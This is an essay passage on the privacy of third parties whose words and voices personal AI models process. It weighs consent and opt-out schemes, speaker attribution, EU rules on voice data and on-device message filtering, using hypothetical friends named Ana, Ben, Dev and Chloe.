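If an assistant needed consent from everyone it affected, one person who dislikes AI or never answers the request could block its use for a whole family. Someone with sixty friends who use assistants would get sixty requests, and would probably start agreeing without reading them, as most people do with cookie banners. People might also feel unable to refuse a friend, because refusing would look like an accusation.

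Letting people opt out would be less of a burden, since the assistant could work until somebody objected. But Dev can't object to an assistant he has never heard of, and the software has to recognize him to leave him out. Chen and colleagues point to the same difficulty with assistants that record who said what. Better attribution prevents mistakes, such as filing Ben's job search under Dev's name, and people can't control their own words without it. But it also means storing more about each person, for longer, in a form that is easier to trace.

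If Ana wears an AI pendant that responds only to her, it needs a sample of her voice and nobody else's. A pendant that notes what each of her friends said has to tell their voices apart. In the EU, voice data used to identify someone has the same special protection as health data, so her friend Ben would have to give explicit consent before the pendant could learn to recognize his voice and attribute his words to him.

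Text is easier to filter because messages already come with a name or a number. Ana's own computer could skip every thread that includes Ben's number before anything reached the company. This would require no profile of Ben and no new law. But a company would have to build the filter, though it gains nothing from an assistant that knows less, and Ana would have to switch it on. The assistant would still read whatever Chloe wrote to Ana about Ben.
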